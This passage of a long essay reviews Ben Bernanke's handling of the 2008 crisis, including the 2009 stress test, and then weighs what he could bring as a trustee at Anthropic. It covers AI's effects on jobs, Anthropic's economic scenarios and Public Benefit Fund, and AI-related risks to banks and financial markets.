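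*The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (Federal Reserve, 2009) sets out the method. Every bank had to estimate its losses and income for 2009 and 2010 under the same two scenarios. One, the baseline, followed the average private forecast, and the other assumed a deeper recession.

| | Baseline 2009 | Baseline 2010 | Adverse 2009 | Adverse 2010 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Economic growth | −2.0% | 2.1% | −3.3% | 0.5% |
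| Average unemployment | 8.4% | 8.8% | 8.9% | 10.3% |
| House prices | −14% | −4% | −22% | −7% |

The regulators said the adverse scenario was not a worst case. Based on past forecasting errors, they estimated a roughly 10% chance that unemployment in 2010 would be as high as the scenario assumed.

Examiners went through the banks' estimates, questioned managers, corrected assumptions that looked too rosy, and compared the figures with results from regulators' own models. They then worked out how much capital each bank needed at that point to end 2010 with at least 6% of its risk-weighted assets in Tier 1 capital, the sturdier kinds of funding that can absorb losses. They also required at least 4% in common equity, the ordinary shareholders' money that takes losses first. Risk-weighted assets count safe holdings, such as government bonds, at less than full value.

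The Federal Reserve (2009) published the results in a second paper on 7 May. In the adverse scenario, the 19 banks would lose $599 billion. Those losses would include 9.1% of the value of their loans, a higher rate than in any two-year period since 1920.

Losses of that size would not have wiped the banks out. They had already written off about $64 billion of the total when they took over other lenders, and they could expect $363 billion of income and reserves to absorb more. That left roughly $172 billion to come out of capital:

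$599 billion − $64 billion − $363 billion = $172 billion

The banks had $837 billion of Tier 1 capital at the end of 2008, so as a group they would have stayed well above 6%. Their weakness was in common equity, which made up only $412 billion of that capital. Subtracting $172 billion leaves $240 billion, about 3% of their $7.8 trillion of risk-weighted assets and short of the required 4%. This is a rough calculation that ignores taxes and dividends.

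The regulators counted each bank's shortfall separately because one bank's surplus can't fill another's gap. Ten banks needed a total of $185 billion. They had already raised or arranged most of it since the end of 2008, partly by selling businesses, and better-than-expected earnings covered a little more. That left a shortfall of $75 billion, including $34 billion at Bank of America.

### Why publishing the results helped

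Bank examiners normally keep their findings secret, but regulators published the results of the 2009 stress test. Bernanke (2009) explained why in a speech four days later. Investors expected large losses but were unusually unsure how large, and the test was meant to narrow the range.

Suppose investors know that two out of ten banks have large hidden losses, but don't know which two. A lender gains little by taking the risk and can put its money elsewhere, so it may avoid all ten. If a credible examiner names the two and says how much capital they need, the other eight can borrow normally again and the two know how much to raise.

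Publishing stress test results works only if people trust the examiner and weak banks have a source of capital. The Treasury had promised to supply any capital that banks could not raise privately. Without that promise, publishing a large shortfall could have started a run on that bank, and regulators would have had a reason to play down bad results. European regulators tested 91 banks in 2010 without a similar backstop for all of them and failed only seven. Ireland's two biggest banks passed, and within months their losses helped push the country into an international bailout.

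Nine of the ten American banks with shortfalls covered them without new government money. The exception was GMAC, which mainly financed car purchases. In *Stress Testing Banks*, Bernanke (2013) called the test one of the critical turning points of the crisis because it gave investors credible information about losses. By the end of 2012, common equity at the 18 largest banks had risen from 5.6% of risk-weighted assets to 11.3%.

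The test probably did much to get banks to raise capital so quickly, but less to end the panic. Share prices had begun to recover in March, two months before the results, and the Fed had announced a large increase in its bond purchases that same month.

The test also had gaps. Unemployment averaged 9.3% in 2009, worse than in the adverse scenario. In 2010, though, it was below the scenario's 10.3%, and house prices held up far better than the regulators had assumed. The Congressional Oversight Panel (2009), which monitored the bank rescue for Congress, noted that the regulators had released results only for the adverse scenario. More seriously, the test measured losses but not the risk of a run, and runs had brought down Bear Stearns and Lehman. Bernanke acknowledged this in the 2009 speech.

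### How well did the response work?

The American economy shrank by about 4% in the recession, compared with more than a quarter between 1929 and 1933. Unemployment peaked at 10% and had fallen to 6.6% when Bernanke left in January 2014. In 2015 the economists Alan Blinder and Mark Zandi estimated that it would have peaked at nearly 16% without the government's and the Fed's measures. Their estimate comes from a model, and it includes the effects of bank rescues and public spending that were not Bernanke's doing. Still, the contrast with the 1930s is large enough that the response as a whole very probably prevented a much deeper slump.

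According to the Fed, borrowers also repaid its main emergency loans in full with interest, and AIG repaid its credit line in January 2011. This shows that the Fed was careful, lucky or both, but it doesn't show that the loans were safe when the Fed made them, because the rescue itself helped their collateral recover its value.

The recovery was slow, and employment did not return to its pre-recession level until spring 2014. Households were still paying off debt and governments were cutting spending, neither of which Bernanke controlled. Critics disagreed about whether the Fed had done too much or too little. In November 2010 a group of economists and investors warned Bernanke in an open letter that buying bonds risked inflation. But inflation ran below the Fed's 2% target for most of 2012 and all of 2013, so the evidence favours those who thought the Fed had done too little.

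### Moral hazard and fairness

The most lasting objection to the rescues is that they create moral hazard, because lenders who expect the government to save a big firm have little reason to look closely at its risks. Bernanke agreed that this was a serious problem, and said at the 2010 hearing that there had to be "a credible way to let firms fail".

Shareholders fared much worse than lenders in the rescues. Bear Stearns' shareholders got $10 a share for stock that had traded above $170 in early 2007, and AIG's shareholders lost most of their company. But lenders to both firms got their money back, and a Fed-financed company paid banks such as Goldman Sachs the full value of bonds that AIG had insured. Lenders decide how much a firm can borrow, so they were the wrong group to protect if the aim was to discourage reckless borrowing.

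Bernanke defended his approach at the Fed's meeting on 16 September by saying that the ideal way to deal with moral hazard was to have clear rules for intervention "before the crisis begins", American Banker reports. Letting a firm fail during a panic in order to discipline its lenders also hurts workers and borrowers who had nothing to do with it. He was right about that, but the Fed had six months between Bear Stearns and Lehman to prepare.

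His successors have not solved the problem. Kevin Warsh, a Fed governor during the rescues, became chair in 2026. At his first congressional hearing as chair, he criticised past bailouts but did not rule out new ones (Williams, 2026, *Warsh doesn't want more bailouts, but won't commit to no bailouts*).

Many Americans also thought the Fed had saved the rich while millions of families lost their homes. Quantitative easing added to this complaint because it raised share prices, and the richest tenth of households owned about four-fifths of all shares. The usual reply is that poorer workers lose their jobs first in a slump and gain most when hiring resumes. That is a good reason to support the economy, but it doesn't justify the terms that AIG's trading partners got. Congress and the Treasury had most of the power to help mortgage borrowers directly.

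The bond purchases have lost favour among policymakers. Levin (2026) writes in *The $19 trillion bond question confronting central banks* that the sceptics won the argument when Warsh took over. Campbell (2026) writes in *To shrink the balance sheet, Fed must move past 2019 fears* that shrinking the Fed's holdings is one of Warsh's top priorities, but warns that the Fed must avoid repeating the market disruption that followed its last attempt.

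### Who checked the Fed?

Bernanke and a few colleagues committed huge sums with little outside review. The Fed at first refused to name the borrowers and fought a Bloomberg News lawsuit that sought similar information. It argued that banks would avoid emergency loans if the public could see who took them. The banks' reluctance to borrow in August 2007 had shown that this was a real risk during the panic, but it became a weaker excuse for secrecy as the months passed. The Fed published the borrowers' names and the details of the loans in December 2010 because the new Dodd-Frank Act required it to.

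The same law required GAO's audit, which found no significant accounting problems but many lax practices. The New York Fed had awarded eight of its ten largest contracts without competition. Officials did not fully document why they had extended loans to affiliates of some investment banks. The Fed had not tracked its total exposure across all the programmes or what it could lose in a bad scenario, a calculation it required from 19 banks in 2009.

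### Judgement and independence

Shah, the Trust's chair, cited Bernanke's judgement and independence in the crisis. The record partly supports him on judgement. Bernanke was slow in August 2007 and again on 16 September 2008, when he had too little information and waited for more. Once he accepted that the danger was real, he acted quickly and on an enormous scale, using untested measures. Most of them were loans that would end by themselves when markets recovered, so a mistake in one of them would have done much less harm than wrongly doing nothing.

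His independence is harder to assess. By law the decision on Lehman belonged to the Fed alone, but Ball concludes that Paulson effectively made it, while Bernanke stayed in Washington and received reports. The Fed had to cooperate with the Treasury on some things, because only the Treasury could put capital into banks, and only after Congress had approved the money, which the House of Representatives at first refused to do. But a loan to Lehman didn't need the Treasury's approval, so deferring to Paulson on it went beyond necessary cooperation.

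Bernanke stood up to politicians better on interest rates and bond purchases. In September 2011 the four Republican leaders in Congress wrote asking him to avoid further extraordinary measures. That week the Fed announced it would shift $400 billion of its holdings into longer-term bonds, over the objections of three of its committee members.

Bernanke was sometimes wrong to resist pressure from markets. The Fed should have cut rates the day after Lehman failed, as many investors hoped it would.

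The emergency loans also led Congress to limit the Fed's powers. The Dodd-Frank Act barred the Fed from rescuing single firms as it had rescued Bear Stearns and AIG. The Fed now also needs the Treasury secretary's approval to open an emergency lending programme for firms that aren't banks.

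## What can a macroeconomist add to the oversight of an AI developer?

When Bernanke joined the Trust, Anthropic named one specific task for him, lending his insight to its economic research. The company's researchers know a great deal about which tasks people give Claude. Whether giving Claude those tasks puts people out of work depends on what then happens to prices, spending and hiring across the country. Macroeconomists study these questions because they look at whole economies instead of single firms or occupations.

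### What Anthropic's usage data measure

The best-known part of the research is the Anthropic Economic Index, which Anthropic breaks down by US state and by hundreds of occupations. The company samples conversations with Claude, and an AI classifier matches each one to a task and the occupation that usually involves it. The classifier would probably record a request to reconcile invoices, for example, as a bookkeeping task. In January 2026, Anthropic (2026) added measures of how hard the task is, how skilled the user and Claude are at it, how much Claude decides for itself, whether Claude succeeds, and whether the task is for work, study or personal use.

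In the June edition, Anthropic (2026) reported that personal use rises from about 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. It also found that people delegate far more in some products than in others. The typical blog post takes 13 rounds of back-and-forth in the chat and office products, but a single prompt in Claude Code, which is built for programmers.

The same report includes the first results from a survey of about 9,700 Claude users, whose answers Anthropic linked to their usage. Over a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their work tasks within a year. Only 10% thought they were likely to lose their own job in that time, a share slightly below the normal yearly rate of job loss in the United States. Respondents worried more about junior colleagues, and over a third put the chance of a junior colleague losing their job above 60%.

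These users differ from typical workers. About 30% have computing or mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of American employees, and only 12% are women. Anthropic also left out people who rarely use Claude, so someone who lost a job to AI and stopped using it for work would be easy to miss.

The usage data have a more basic limit. If a law firm starts using Claude to draft contracts, Anthropic can count the drafts, but it can't see whether the firm hired fewer paralegals, took on more clients, or drove a slower competitor out of business. Anthropic also sees little of how people use other companies' models. To learn about total employment or wages, economists have to combine the usage data with payroll records and official statistics.

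In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, written for the investment firm Apollo, Edlich and Slok (2026) matched Anthropic's data to 321 occupations and compared those heavily exposed to AI with the rest from 2015 to 2025. After 2023, real wage growth in the exposed occupations declined by 6.7%, with no detectable change in employment. They estimated the lost income at $28 billion a year for 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each.

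If AI caused the decline, that would be a serious finding. But the decline was largest among low-paid service workers, and top earners showed no significant effect, which is odd because highly paid people use AI more. Low-paid Americans also got unusually large raises during the labour shortages of 2021 and 2022, so the end of those raises may explain part of the later slowdown.

### Why automating a task need not remove a job

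Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* describes jobs as bundles of tasks, using a nurse as the example. AI might chart a patient's vital signs and order supplies for the ward, but it can't bathe the patient. The nurse also gets new tasks, such as checking how well an AI system sorts incoming patients by urgency. Knowing which tasks are automated isn't enough to predict whether the hospital will end up with fewer nurses or with nurses who do more.

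AI's effect on jobs depends heavily on demand for the work. Suppose a country has 100,000 bookkeepers, whose customers pay $10 billion a year. If AI takes over 30% of the hours in every set of accounts, the same accounts need only 70,000 people. But bookkeeping also becomes cheaper, so some shops that used to do their own accounts may decide to pay for help.

| Extra bookkeeping that customers buy | Bookkeepers needed | Change in jobs |
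| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 70,000 | −30% |
| 20% | 84,000 | −16% |
| 43% | 100,000 | None |
| 60% | 112,000 | +12% |

The automated share of the work is 30% in every row. If bookkeepers also spend time checking the AI's work, each figure in the second column goes up.

Even if customers buy no extra bookkeeping, they have money left over. Suppose the AI costs $0.5 billion a year and bookkeepers' pay and other costs fall by $3 billion. Competition then cuts the customers' bill from $10 billion to $7.5 billion. If customers spend the saved $2.5 billion on other things, and each $100,000 of spending supports one job, that creates 25,000 jobs elsewhere. Those jobs could be in restaurants or on building sites, and a bookkeeper who is laid off may not want them or be able to do them.

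The customers might also save the money, at least for a while. If 30,000 former bookkeepers each cut their spending by $20,000, other businesses lose $600 million in sales, enough to eliminate another 6,000 jobs. A researcher who looked only at bookkeeping would miss both the 25,000 new jobs and the 6,000 further losses.

### Why speed matters

The speed of the change can matter as much as its size. Suppose 4,000 of the 100,000 bookkeepers retire or change careers each year, and demand for bookkeeping stays flat.

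If the 30,000 jobs disappear over ten years, employers need to cut 3,000 a year, and they can do it without dismissing anyone because 4,000 workers leave each year anyway. If the jobs disappear over two years, employers must cut 15,000 a year, so 11,000 people a year lose their jobs, or 22,000 in all. Over four years, the total would be 14,000.

Even gradual displacement of workers by AI would harm some people. If employers who used to hire 4,000 new bookkeepers a year hire only 1,000, most of the harm falls on young people who never get a first job. The first sign would therefore be weak entry-level hiring, with few layoffs and little change in the unemployment rate.

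### Anthropic's scenarios for 2030

Anthropic's economists published a model of the whole US economy in September 2026, two months after Bernanke's appointment. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) divides workers into those in cognitive occupations, such as managers and office staff, and everyone else. Users choose how many tasks AI affects, how widely people adopt it, how much it raises productivity, and how often it replaces people instead of helping them. The model calculates growth, wages and unemployment up to 2030. The table combines figures from the paper, the company's web page and *How AI might reshape the economy* (Brown, 2026).

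| By 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of all tasks that use AI | 4% | 12% | Nearly a third |
| Size of the economy compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32% |
| Employment in cognitive occupations | Little change | About −4% | More than −20% |
| Unemployment | Up 0.1 points | 4.6% | Nearly 12% |
| Workers' share of national income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

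In the extreme scenario, pay in cognitive occupations is 11.5% lower than without AI, but pay in other occupations is 34% higher. This is because the economists treat different tasks as complements, so having more of one makes the others more valuable. If architects can design houses in an afternoon, a country still can't build many more houses until it has more builders, so builders' pay rises. In the model, when one kind of task becomes 10% cheaper relative to the others, people use only about 5% more of it and spend most of the money they save on the tasks that are still scarce.

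Workers as a group gain almost nothing in this scenario. Without AI, they would receive 60% of a $33.6 trillion economy, which is about $20.1 trillion. In the extreme scenario, they receive 45.2% of $44.4 trillion, which is also about $20.1 trillion. Nearly all of the extra $10.8 trillion goes to the owners of capital.

Korinek and colleagues don't assign probabilities to the scenarios. The omissions they acknowledge include business cycles, disruption in financial markets, and the loop in which displaced workers spend less, causing more job losses. In the bookkeeping example, their model would include the first 30,000 lost jobs but not the next 6,000.

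Bernanke spent most of his academic career on the subjects in that list. Mass layoffs of people with large mortgages could set off the financial accelerator. In the extreme scenario, nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed, which would very likely disrupt house prices and banks. Unemployment could then rise well above the 12% in the table. Bernanke may never have discussed the model with its designers, but his knowledge of these financial effects is what would add most to it.

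According to Anthropic, the outside economists who reviewed the model had other objections. Some doubted that exposed occupations would shrink at all, and some thought the extreme scenario was more of a thought experiment. Others thought the modest scenario understated effects already visible in the data. More than one argued that the model underestimates how much AI could speed up technological progress. Even in the model's extreme scenario, faster research raises labour productivity by well under 1% by 2030, because physical tasks such as running laboratory experiments hold research back.

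### Amodei's forecast and the evidence so far

In May 2025, Dario Amodei told Axios that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and push unemployment to 10–20%. In June 2026, he wrote that AI could disrupt the labour market more than earlier technologies had, and for longer, Fortune (2026) reported.

Of the scenarios Anthropic's economists published, only the extreme one reaches the unemployment range Amodei gave. The two are consistent, because Amodei said what could happen and the economists did not say which scenario was likely. But a board planning for 12% unemployment should make different decisions from one planning for 4.6%, so a trustee could reasonably ask the directors which rate they are planning for.

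The evidence on jobs doesn't yet match Amodei's forecast. US unemployment was 4.3% in February 2026, when Fed governor Lisa Cook gave her *Opening Remarks for the “AI and Productivity across the Economy” Panel* (Cook, 2026). She saw falling demand for coders and rising unemployment among recent graduates, but no clear effect on the country as a whole. In September, Korinek and colleagues still described the effects in national data as relatively muted.

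Michael Barr, another Fed governor, reviewed the research in a speech that same February, *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?* (Barr, 2026). He cites a study of payroll records in which employment fell for young workers in occupations exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, relative to both young workers in other fields and older workers in the same field. He also cites a New York Fed survey in which many more firms using AI planned to retrain staff than to lay them off. This is roughly what the slow version of the bookkeeping example would look like.

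The productivity evidence is also thin at the national level. Barr notes that US productivity has grown quickly for about five years, but that growth began during the pandemic, before many firms used generative AI. In December 2025, only 17% of American businesses told the Census Bureau they used AI, and about 30% of those with more than 250 employees did. One study he cites estimates that AI could add 0.3 to 0.9 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade. The top of that range would be similar to the gain from the internet in the late 1990s.

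Anthropic has changed much faster than most firms. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that by August, interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour worked by employees. Staff produced more code and closed more sales per person, and junior jobs made up a smaller share of technical hiring. Non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Wilmers and colleagues suggest that Anthropic could be a leading indicator for the rest of the economy. It might be, but few employers build AI themselves or grow nearly as fast, and a growing company can hire more junior staff even as their share of hiring falls.

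AI seems to have made it harder for some young people to start a career, but it doesn't seem to have raised unemployment much yet. Amodei's five-year forecast could still prove right, since it runs until 2030. In Anthropic's model, the three scenarios differ little until after 2027, so stable employment in 2026 is consistent with all of them. Anton Korinek told Brown that the next year or two will show how fast capabilities, adoption and productivity are rising. These are better early signs than the unemployment rate, which may not rise until many people have already lost their jobs.

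### Can the Fed fix unemployment caused by AI?

Cook argued that cutting interest rates might not cure unemployment caused by AI without adding to inflation. Suppose many office workers lose their jobs while hospitals and building firms are short of staff. Cheaper loans would lead people to order more building work, and builders would raise their prices, but few of the office workers would become electricians that year. Cook thinks education and training policies may suit the problem better.

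Barr similarly distinguishes between cyclical unemployment, which comes from too little spending, and structural unemployment, which comes from a lasting mismatch between workers and jobs. He adds that officials may find it hard to tell which they face. Both could easily occur at once. In the bookkeeping example, a rate cut might restore many of the 6,000 jobs lost to lower spending, but it wouldn't bring back the original 30,000. Anthropic therefore can't assume that the central bank will undo the job losses its AI causes.

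Barr set out three scenarios of his own:

- AI spreads gradually, productivity and wages rise, and most displaced workers retrain or find new jobs.
- AI improves and spreads so fast that the country gets a "jobless boom", in which output soars and large numbers of people can't find work at all.
- Progress stalls or demand for AI disappoints, and the main danger moves from workers to the investors and lenders who paid for the boom.

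In February, Barr thought the evidence best fitted gradual adoption. AI capabilities have improved quickly since then, so a technical stall now looks less likely, though demand could still disappoint. Anthropic's scenarios leave out this third possibility. In all of them, AI makes the economy larger without a recession along the way.

In a Wall Street Journal article in November 2025, before he became Fed chair, Kevin Warsh argued that AI would raise productivity and hold down prices, and that the Fed shouldn't treat strong growth and rising pay as causes of inflation. Barr called the AI boom "unlikely to be a reason for lowering policy rates", because companies are borrowing heavily to build data centres and may push up the price of electricity. Both may be right at different times, since the construction adds to spending first and much of the extra output comes later, once firms have learned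 to use AI well.

### What Bernanke has said about technology and growth

Bernanke faced a milder version of the problem as a Fed governor in 2003. The recession had ended two years earlier, but American employers still had fewer people on their payrolls than when it ended. In a speech that November, *The Jobless Recovery*, he considered several explanations and put most weight on rapid productivity growth, which let firms meet the extra demand without hiring. He expected jobs to return as spending caught up, and in 2004 employers added about 2 million.

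The 2003 case is encouraging about his judgement on this subject, but it only partly resembles the case of AI. Back then, firms needed the same kinds of workers again once demand recovered. If AI can do the work, a firm may meet higher demand by buying more computing instead of hiring more people.

A decade later, in *Economic Prospects for the Long Run*, a May 2013 speech to graduates of Bard College at Simon's Rock, Bernanke disputed the view that the great age of invention was over. He conceded that daily life had changed less in the previous 50 years than in the 50 before that, when many Americans first got electricity and indoor plumbing. But he thought the pessimists underrated how many people around the world were doing research, how easily they could share ideas, and how large the market was for a successful invention. He also told the graduates that they would have to reinvent themselves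 many times during their working lives.

His optimism about invention has held up well. He said less in 2013 about who would bear the burden of reinvention, which is easier for a 22-year-old graduate than for a 55-year-old claims manager. He was more guarded in his statement on joining the Trust, where he described the "range of outcomes" as enormous.

### Deciding how fast to release a model

When Anthropic's directors weigh safety tests against revenue, an economist could estimate how much delaying a model would help workers. In the bookkeeping example, doubling the time from two years to four saves 8,000 people from losing their jobs, a real benefit but less than half of the 22,000.

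The benefit of a delay also depends on what other companies do. If Anthropic held back a bookkeeping model for six months while a rival sold one just as good, most of the 22,000 would lose their jobs on the same schedule. A delay makes more sense when Anthropic is well ahead, or when governments or other developers agree to wait too. Otherwise, Anthropic might do more good by helping its customers retrain staff. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says the company is working on this with customers, but that voluntary action can't replace a government response.

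### Deciding what to publish about jobs

Anthropic has mixed motives when it talks about AI's effect on jobs. A frightening forecast makes its products look powerful to investors, but it may also anger voters and bring regulation. A reassuring forecast has the opposite effects. Readers have reason to wonder whether the company would publish a finding that hurt it.

Anthropic's record so far is fairly good. It published its reviewers' unresolved criticisms alongside its scenarios, and a month before its stock market listing it reported its shift away from junior hiring. Bernanke could press for stricter practices, much as he did at the Bank of England. Anthropic could set publication dates in advance, so that nobody can delay an awkward result, and check each year which of its earlier assumptions were wrong.

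Outsiders want this information too. In July, more than 200 economists, executives and researchers signed an open letter asking policymakers to prioritize research on AI's economic effects, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic can measure how people use Claude much better than any government.

### Helping displaced workers through the Public Benefit Fund

The largest decision may be about money. On 18 October 2026, Anthropic announced plans for a Public Benefit Fund, which would receive 5% of the company's stock if stockholders approved. According to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises 50%, starting from a set baseline, so the fund could hold 9% if the value reached 2.25 times the baseline. The company chose the labour market as its example of what the fund might address. It had already committed $200 million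 to studying and addressing the problem, but said that "bolder approaches may be needed". The options it mentioned included large donations to charities and direct payments to particular groups of people.

*Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to new 'public benefit' fund* (Business Standard, 2026) reports that the 5% commitment and earlier pledges by the founders and employees would together bring the shares meant for the public good to roughly 20%.

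At the $1.5 trillion valuation that Reuters reported before the listing, 5% of Anthropic is worth $75 billion. In the substantial scenario, about 2.5% of American workers, or some 4 million people, have to leave cognitive occupations by 2030. If the fund sold everything and divided the money among them, each would get a single payment of about $18,000. That would help a family through a few months without work but replace only a small part of the income from a lost career. In the extreme scenario, several times as many people would have to leave these occupations.

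If AI spreads quickly and Anthropic earns much of the profit, the fund's shares will be worth most when the most people need help. But if a financial crash and mass layoffs happened at the same time, the fund would shrink just as people needed it. Bernanke might well suggest selling some of the shares early and holding the money in safer assets.

Someone also has to decide who qualifies. A bookkeeper might lose a job because of AI, a recession or a badly run employer, and often all three contribute. Congress faced this problem with its programme for workers displaced by foreign trade, which required officials to establish that trade had caused the layoffs. The Economic Index can't show whether AI caused a particular layoff either. Anthropic could avoid the question by paying everyone in a hard-hit occupation or town, but many of them would have lost nothing. Barr calls the historical record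 of efforts to help workers through such changes "not encouraging".

Three days after the announcement, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that the company had not disclosed who would oversee the fund or who would receive its money. A trustee could usefully advise on both, and it would be easier to do so before the first payments go out.

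### Why not just hire economists?

Anthropic already employs economists, including Korinek. Charles Jones, a leading expert on economic growth, helped write the September paper, and Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Emi Nakamura were among those who commented on a draft. Several of these people know more about automation or wages than Bernanke does. If Anthropic had only needed help with its research, it could have offered him a consulting contract.

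The objection is right about the research, but it doesn't address what happens to the findings. Economists employed by the company answer to the managers whose products they study. They can warn that a release will eliminate jobs, but they can't do much if the managers go ahead anyway. A trustee doesn't work for those managers and helps to choose most of the directors, so he can ask the board what it did with the warning.

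A trustee with no training in economics could ask the same thing and pay an outside economist to help. But it takes some knowledge to notice that a model leaves out recessions, or that a reassuring survey reached mostly programmers and managers, and trustees who missed such a gap might not think to hire an expert to look for it. Bernanke would probably notice, though a good labour economist would serve the Trust better on many questions about individual workers.

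## Which tools of financial oversight carry over to AI?

Bernanke knows more about failing banks than about automation. Since the Depression, and especially since 2008, governments have developed ways to stop one bank's failure from hurting everybody else. Some of these might work for AI, but that depends on the danger, and people use "systemic risk" to refer to several different dangers.

AI could damage the financial system, for example by helping criminals break into many banks at once. The AI investment boom could end in a crash that hurts the whole economy, even if every model works perfectly. AI could also fail in many places at once if hospitals, power companies and offices come to rely on the same few models. Bank regulators can order banks to improve their defences against hackers. They have some influence over the lending behind the boom, but almost none over how a hospital uses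 AI.

The European Union's AI Act uses "systemic risk" in yet another sense, for dangers that come from the abilities of the most powerful general-purpose models and could affect health, safety or society on a large scale. In finance, the phrase refers more to the connections between institutions. Both meanings appear in *Warning on systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026), published by the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), the EU body that watches for threats to the financial system as a whole.

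### Mythos and the banks

On 7 April 2026, three months before Bernanke joined the Trust, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and then Fed chair Jerome Powell called the heads of America's biggest banks to an urgent meeting about Mythos, a new Anthropic model. Anthropic said Mythos could find and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and web browser if a user told it to. According to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026), Bessent and Powell summoned the chief executives of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs. Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan Chase could not attend.

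Anthropic had given only a few companies, including Amazon, Apple and JPMorgan, access to Mythos so that they could repair important software before similar models became available. None of the weaknesses Anthropic described was specific to banks, but in one test its security team compromised a browser so that a hacker's website could read data from another site, such as the victim's bank.

The ESRB's warning explains why this could threaten many banks at once. When researchers find a flaw in a program, they usually give its maker 90 days to fix it with an update, called a patch, before they tell the public. Banks then test the patch to make sure it doesn't break anything else. Experts used to need days or weeks to turn a flaw into a working attack, but the newest models can do it in minutes or hours.

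Suppose a bank can test 20 urgent patches a week and usually receives 10. If AI finds 100 serious flaws in one week, the bank needs five weeks to test all the patches. Until then, it must either leave some flaws open to attackers or install untested patches that might crash its payment system. Other banks use much of the same software, so they face this choice at the same time.

European regulators reacted quickly. The ESRB raised its assessment of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" in March to "severe" in June, according to its *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026). The European Central Bank (ECB) gave the euro area's largest banks, which it supervises, until 31 October to produce plans for dealing with the threat. The order also covered the European units of four big American banks, according to Pape's *ECB tells banks* (2026).

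American regulators relied more on questions than on rules. By late May, they had set no formal expectations, Pape (2026) reported in *ECB tells banks to speed tech fixes as AI shrinks the clock*. Their guidance also left out AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. State attorneys general asked Congress to rely more on rules, according to Pape (2026) in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*.

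By October, the Fed and two other US regulators were asking banks about their use of advanced models, according to Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026), in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*. The regulators asked, for example, whether banks used Chinese technology and could control increasingly autonomous systems. The Bank of England and the ECB were pressing banks for better recovery plans. That month, the security company CrowdStrike said that a person in China had probably used a Chinese AI agent and Anthropic's Claude Code to hack South Korean banks.

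This attack resembled what officials had feared in April, but it did not cause a wider banking crisis. AI also helps defenders find flaws first, but the ESRB expects attackers to gain more in the short to medium term because banks must keep their systems running while they repair them. That seems likely, although nobody knows how long the advantage will last.

Existing bank regulation can address much of this problem, since supervisors already inspect banks' computer systems. But supervisors have no general power to decide when an AI developer releases a model.

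### The AI boom as a financial risk

Even banks with excellent defences against hackers could suffer if the AI boom ended badly. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, described this danger in June in *Progress and peril* (2026). It expected the five largest hyperscalers, the technology companies that run the biggest data centres, to spend over $1 trillion on AI in 2025 and 2026. Their spending commitments were growing faster than their earnings and spare cash, so some had begun to borrow.

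The companies may be spending so much partly because they expect only a few winners. Suppose five firms compete for a market worth $100 billion, and each spends $16 billion for a one-in-five chance of winning it. That chance is worth $20 billion, so the spending makes sense for each firm. But if the market turns out to be worth only $50 billion, the firms together lose $30 billion of the $80 billion they spent. The BIS modeled such a contest in more detail and found that the whole sector could lose money if AI disappointed.

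Some of the money also moves in a circle. A chip maker might invest $10 billion in an AI developer, which then spends it on the chip maker's products. The chip maker reports $10 billion in sales, although no outside customer has paid for anything. Anthropic has a similar deal. In November 2025, Nvidia and Microsoft agreed to invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic, which committed to buying $30 billion of computing from Microsoft. Anthropic also has plenty of outside customers, but such deals make it harder to judge demand across the industry.

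The BIS compared the AI boom with the canal and railway manias of the 1830s and 1840s, the electrification boom of the 1920s and the dotcom boom of the 1990s. In each case, a real technological advance attracted more money than it could repay, and a recession followed. A crash in share prices could do more harm now because American households hold more of their wealth in shares. It could also spread abroad, since US companies make up about 64% of a leading index of global shares.

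Central banks repeated the warning in November. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) said that share prices depended on "very ambitious earnings expectations". The ECB thought banks had little directly at stake in AI companies but could lose money through their links with investment funds and other lenders. The review also pointed to "extreme market concentration" in American technology firms, according to Xinhua's *ECB warns of looming risks from AI valuations, sovereigns, geopolitics* (2026).

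Central Banking's *ECB and FOMC highlight financial stability risks from AI bubble* (2026) reports that Fed officials had similar concerns. Some were also considering a half-point rise in interest rates in December. But a rate rise to control inflation could itself start a crash, as the BIS had pointed out in June.

In his speech *AI, the Economy, and Financial Stability*, Fed vice chair Jefferson (2025) gave reasons to think the AI boom is safer than the dotcom boom. Most of the leading AI companies had solid and growing profits, while many dotcoms had almost none. AI shares were also cheaper relative to profits, and by one measure there were only about 50 listed AI companies, compared with more than 1,000 dotcoms at the peak. Jefferson added that AI companies had borrowed little so far, but he could already see this changing.

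In *Financing the AI boom*, BIS economists Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026) wrote that the risks to financial stability "appear moderate", even though they expected much more borrowing. They were more concerned about how far share prices had moved ahead of prices in debt markets.

More borrowing weakens Jefferson's case, because unpaid debts could set off the financial accelerator and reduce lending to businesses outside AI.

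The amount of damage depends on how the lenders are funded. A growing share of the money comes from private credit, which is lending to companies by investment funds instead of banks. The ECB compared this market with subprime mortgages in 2006, according to Ara's *The ECB warns of the AI bubble*. Each was worth around $1.5 trillion, but relative to the US economy, private credit is only about half as large as subprime was. Most of its funding is also long-term, so investors can't all withdraw it in a panic.

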